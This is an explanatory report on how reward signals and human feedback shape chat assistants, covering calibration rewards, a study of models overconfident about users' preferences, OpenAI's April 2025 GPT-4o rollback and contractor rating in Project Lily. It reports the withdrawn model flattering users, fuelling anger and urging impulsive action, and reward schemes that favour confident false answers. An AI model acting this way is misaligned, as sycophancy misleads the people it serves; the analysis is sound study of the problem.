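An assistant with a 60 percent chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 60 percent confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100 percent. The expected reward is highest when the assistant reports the true probability $p$. That reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the assistant still benefits from finding the answer most likely to be correct.

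Damani and colleagues took this approach in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, cites their work as an example of calibration used as a soft constraint, a goal that training encourages but doesn't strictly enforce. *Position* also proposes a related task in which the assistant estimates its chance of success before answering. Developers would compare the estimate with the assistant's actual accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question.

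*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes two other methods, which teach the assistant when to decline. One first trains a model to abstain when it is uncertain and then restores its general abilities. The other rewards higher uncertainty on predictions that turn out to be wrong. The survey also reports that methods with good calibration across many questions often do poorly at picking out the right answer among several attempts at one question, a result similar to PPO-M's lower AUC.

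Scoring confidence against the truth requires knowing the correct answers, and *Position* notes that an assistant can't compute its own accuracy without an outside source of them. Such a source exists for mathematics and trivia but not for most requests for advice. PPO-M and PPO-C avoid the need for one by using preference labels or reward scores instead, but they would then reward high confidence in any false answer that raters prefer or the reward model scores highly.

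### Uncertainty about what the user wants

An assistant can also be too sure of what its user prefers. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* with eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one of their examples, a user establishes a preference by saying that she likes savoury food. That preference becomes uncertain when she later mentions exploring local bakeries, and is revised when she eventually says that she has come to enjoy something sweet.

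Researchers first asked people which kind of reply they preferred in 500 conversations, collecting three judgements for each. The assistant's possible strategies were to act on the remembered preference, ask for more information, check whether the preference still holds, offer several options or change course. For each state, the researchers worked out which strategies people found acceptable. They then had the models continue simulated conversations, and a panel of language models judged which strategy each reply mainly used.

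| State of the preference | People who chose a reply that acts on it | Models' replies that mainly act on it | Acceptable strategy in models' own replies | Acceptable strategy when choosing among four replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% | 36.9% | 82.4% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% | 47.9% | 83.5% |

The share of acceptable replies fell by 46 points when the preference was uncertain and by 35 points when the user had revised it, even though more strategies counted as acceptable in those states. The models could usually recognise a suitable reply, and when the researchers told them which strategy to use, they carried it out on 95 percent of turns, but they struggled to choose one unprompted. Giving them a record of the user's preferences had almost no effect. Instructions and worked examples mostly made them more cautious everywhere,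 including where they should have acted.

The study does not isolate preference training as the cause. Dey and colleagues tested finished assistants, and the assistants' habit of acting on whatever the user said earlier could come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or the way developers build memory into their products. The human choices also count against the simple claim that raters reward overconfidence, since people overwhelmingly rejected the overconfident reply when the user's preference was in doubt. But people could see the reason for doubt in these conversations, which raters usually can't do when they read a guessed fact.

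Further training with GRPO and a reward for suitable, well-executed replies raised the four open models' average share of acceptable replies from 48.0 to 55.5 percent. DPO on the same task brought smaller gains by most measures. Adding a second reward, for matching the model's internal representation of its strategy to the full distribution of people's choices in each state, raised the share to 65.5 percent. Dey and colleagues used the distribution because people accept several strategies in the same situation, and a single winning label would have recorded only one.

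## What has been observed in ChatGPT and its rating workforce

There is some direct evidence that poor feedback reaches ChatGPT, whereas experiments can show only what such feedback would do to an assistant. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users, and traced the problem partly to users' own ratings. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors paid to rate ChatGPT's answers had lost their jobs for letting AI do the work. The bias in users' ratings is probably harder to correct than the contractors' use of AI.

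### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

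After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources, rather than a single reward model. These signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers decide how much weight each signal gets, and they test many small changes separately before combining them into one update.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases,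 but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Changing the weights can reverse the result even if the individual scores stay the same. Suppose a user announces a plan to quit a job with no savings. A candid reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the candid reply leads by 0.4 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2), but if it has two-fifths, the flattering reply leads by 0.2.

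Testing each change separately could miss the problem, as the same example shows. If three changes each take 0.15 off the candid reply's lead of 0.4, any one of them leaves it ahead by 0.25, but all three together put it behind by 0.05. OpenAI gave no actual weights or scores in either account, so these numbers only illustrate its explanation.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but restoring the old version didn't test it, because that reversed every change at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without it, and it reports no such comparison in either account. Thumbs data also wasn't entirely new to the company's training. In the first account, OpenAI describes it as one of the user signals it uses to teach models how to apply its principles, and attributes the problem to the update focusing too much on short-term feedback.

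The episode fits only part of the critics' complaint. OpenAI appears to have given too much weight to a signal with a known bias, or too little to the one that had been correcting it. But it did weight its signals differently, so it was not treating every kind of feedback as equally reliable.

### Why testing did not stop the release

The update's results on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets before release, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no release test tracked sycophancy.

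Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk at length with each new model, said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against favourable numbers and went ahead because users had responded well. It later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update. It measured thumbs clicks, users' side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly counted the same reactions that the new reward signal had trained the model to produce. A model that had learned to please users should therefore do well on it. OpenAI's researchers had raised a similar concern in 2019 about testing a model with the raters who trained it.

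Afterwards, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and giving hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It planned an earlier trial phase with volunteers for some releases.

In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help when a user quits a job and regrets it a month later, but not when a user never discovers that an answer was false. OpenAI does not commit in either account to dropping thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from training.

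### What a thumbs-up records

Unlike a preference comparison, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually rates a single answer. It also doesn't show the user's reason, so a thumbs-down can mean that the answer was wrong, too long, or correct but unwelcome. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Only some users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do may not resemble the rest. Suppose 2 percent of the people who like an answer click thumbs-up and 10 percent of those who dislike it click thumbs-down. If 10,000 people receive a flattering but false answer, and 9,000 like it because they don't notice the error while the rest dislike it, the answer gets 180 positive and 100 negative clicks. If another 10,000 people receive a correct answer that half of them dislike because they don't want to hear it, that answer gets 100 positive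 and 500 negative clicks.

| Answer | Users who like it | Positive share of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering and false | 90% | 64% |
| Correct but unwelcome | 50% | 17% |

The rates are invented, but they separate two kinds of distortion. Unequal willingness to click makes both answers look less popular than they are. A developer could reduce that problem by asking a random sample of users, but the false answer would still lead because most users can't tell that it is false.

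Collecting more clicks would not help either, because, as with other shared errors, it would only make a reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. A penalty for uncertainty would still leave the flattering answer ahead. Wen and colleagues' experiment with Chatbot Arena votes suggests the same danger.

### Rating answers in Project Lily

Paid reviewers can follow instructions that users never see, including instructions to mark down flattery. Drawing on leaked documents and a person who works with the prompts, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies. The contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of generated answers.

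Reviewers rate replies from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of the same investigation. They are supposed to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy, emojis and excessive "AI-speak". They also mark down replies in which it pretends to be human. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may say it found some information but may not claim experience as a chef.

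This format collects much more information than a choice between two answers. Numerical ratings can show that both answers are bad, and critiques can explain why. Summaries of the user's intent can show when two reviewers have read a prompt differently, for instance if one thinks the user wants comfort and the other a plan. OpenAI's public descriptions of its training do not explain how it uses such ratings, so it is unclear how much of this information reaches the training process.

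Reviewers also have to guess what the user meant. Some conversations come with a "user memories summary" of what the person has previously used ChatGPT for, which can make guessing easier. Cox reports that the summary can also include where the person may live. OpenAI told him that it runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter before reviewers see them, but acknowledged that personal details can get through.

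One reviewer told 404 Media that the guidelines keep changing. Tom's Hardware reports the complaint that they are often self-contradictory, while IBTimes Australia says more mildly that they have at times contradicted one another. Both describe the same contractor's experience, so they are not independent reports. Such instructions could easily clash. For example, one guide calls for an "appropriately warm" style, but reviewers are also meant to encourage restrained, professional language.

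Changing guidelines can make careful reviewers look unreliable. Suppose reviewers are first told to prefer warm replies and later to prefer plain ones, and they all follow the instructions exactly. If half the ratings date from each period, the combined data will show an even split between warm and plain replies. A method that estimates reliability from agreement might also score people who worked mainly in the shorter period as unreliable. The developer could avoid both errors by recording the version of the guide used for each rating and discarding or reinterpreting the old ratings.

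### What users and paid reviewers can judge

Users and paid reviewers have different information and different reasons to give feedback.

| | Users who click thumbs | Project Lily reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone who chooses to click | Contractors |
| What they see | Their own conversation, usually one answer | A stranger's conversation and several answers |
| What they know best | What they wanted and whether the advice worked | What the guidelines ask for |
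| What they gain | A way to register approval or annoyance | Pay and continued work |

Neither users nor paid reviewers reliably check facts. Tom's Hardware reports that Project Lily reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, and infers that at least one other team probably does. If no other signal covers accuracy, a polished false answer could please users and fully meet a style guide. Paid reviewers can therefore correct the bias towards flattery but leave in place errors that neither they nor users notice.

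The conversations they review also overrepresent some users. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI makes chats eligible for model improvement by default on its Free, Plus and Pro plans but not on Enterprise, Business and Education. Reviewers will mostly see consumers' conversations, even if business customers want, for example, shorter or more technical answers.

Other companies have people review conversations too. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve Claude. According to IBTimes Australia, it limits this review to users who have opted in. Mynavi News' *Copilotのプロンプトや画像、人間の委託作業員がレビュー* (2026) summarises a later 404 Media report about contractors who rate images made by Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They judge whether an image follows the user's request, preserves the original picture and looks natural. Some of the requests are for sexualised edits of pictures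 of people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that this kind of material might change quality raters' judgement, but the 404 Media report doesn't test that.

OpenAI didn't directly answer when 404 Media asked whether it had told users that contractors might read their prompts. After publication, it pointed to a page on its site stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". It also changed its help page on opting out, but Tom's Hardware found no mention of human reviewers in the new text. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that users have since objected to outsiders reviewing their chats in a proposed class action.

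### Pay and supervision

The Project Lily contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour for "very rote" work. IBTimes Australia reports that the firm Crossing Hurdles does some of the recruiting and that Mercor handles payment. Mercor connects technology companies with experts who train and test AI models, and a funding round in November 2026 valued it at $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

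Reviewers with high hourly pay may still lack time to think. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) cites journalist Josh Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 workers on AI training platforms, almost all of whom described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. A lawsuit in Texas alleges that Mercor misclassifies its experts as contractors, monitors their screens and deducted hours before paying them. Outlier, a platform owned by Mercor's competitor Scale AI, can close a worker's account without notice and for any reason.

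These accounts come from several platforms, and none measures the quality of ratings. But they suggest that contractors keep their jobs by working at the expected pace and satisfying whoever audits their work. This encourages good ratings only if the auditor can recognise them.

### Contractors who use AI to rate AI

Some contractors save time by having a language model do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three people who worked on OpenAI projects, each of which can include more than ten thousand contractors. All three said that reviewers are not allowed to use AI. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using it, and one of the contractors admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

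OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the excerpt in EditorDavid (2026), *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI*. Mercor, for which two of the contractors had worked, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. Mercor said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. This statement and the internal rules are good evidence that the problem is real and that companies try to control it.

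Judging by the rules, AI use also seems difficult to detect. Contractors who audit other contractors may not use automatic AI detectors, which are unreliable according to one internal document. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and they must not tell a suspect which signs they noticed. Most of these signs appear in written critiques rather than in numerical scores, so someone who writes their own comments but copies the model's scores would be harder to catch.

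Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that a language model's ratings aren't always worse than a person's. But when a rater copies a model's verdict, the developer believes it has an independent human opinion. Suppose three people judge a pair and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If two of them copy the same model, which is also right 80 percent of the time, those two decide every vote, and the majority is right only 80 percent of the time.

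A developer who looks for bad raters by measuring agreement could then blame the one who did the work, because that rater sometimes disagrees with the majority formed by the two who copied the model.

One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" have been caught in a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a usable rate. Dismissals reflect only the cases that auditors found. In its statement, Mercor addresses removing the person but not what happens to ratings the person has already submitted. Unless the company discards those ratings, the dismissals protect only future data.

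### Deliberate misrating

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, described either paying no attention and choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, hoping to sabotage the training. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reproduces the full quotation, which does not include the companies' names. The account is therefore evidence that sabotage occurs in the industry, but not that it has affected ChatGPT.

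The contractor also doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. The formula for random label flips supports that doubt if saboteurs are rare. A rater who chooses at random gets half the pairs wrong, and one who always picks the worse answer gets them all wrong.

| Share of labels affected | Extra labels needed if the rater picks at random | Extra labels needed if the rater picks the worse answer |
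|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 23% | 56% |

These figures assume that everyone else rates accurately and that saboteurs receive a random selection of pairs. One person could do more damage in a specialised project with few raters, or where nobody else judges the same pair. When several people judge each pair, sabotage is one of the easier problems to detect. A rater who always picks the worse answer will disagree with colleagues far more often than chance, and a developer can discard or even reverse those votes. A rater who votes randomly can also be detected by their low agreement with colleagues, but their votes contain no information to recover.

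A company could measure the remaining damage by removing the ratings of everyone it has dismissed, retraining the assistant, and comparing the original and retrained versions on questions with known answers. This would show how much the misconduct it found had affected the model, but not the effect of ratings from people its auditors never caught.
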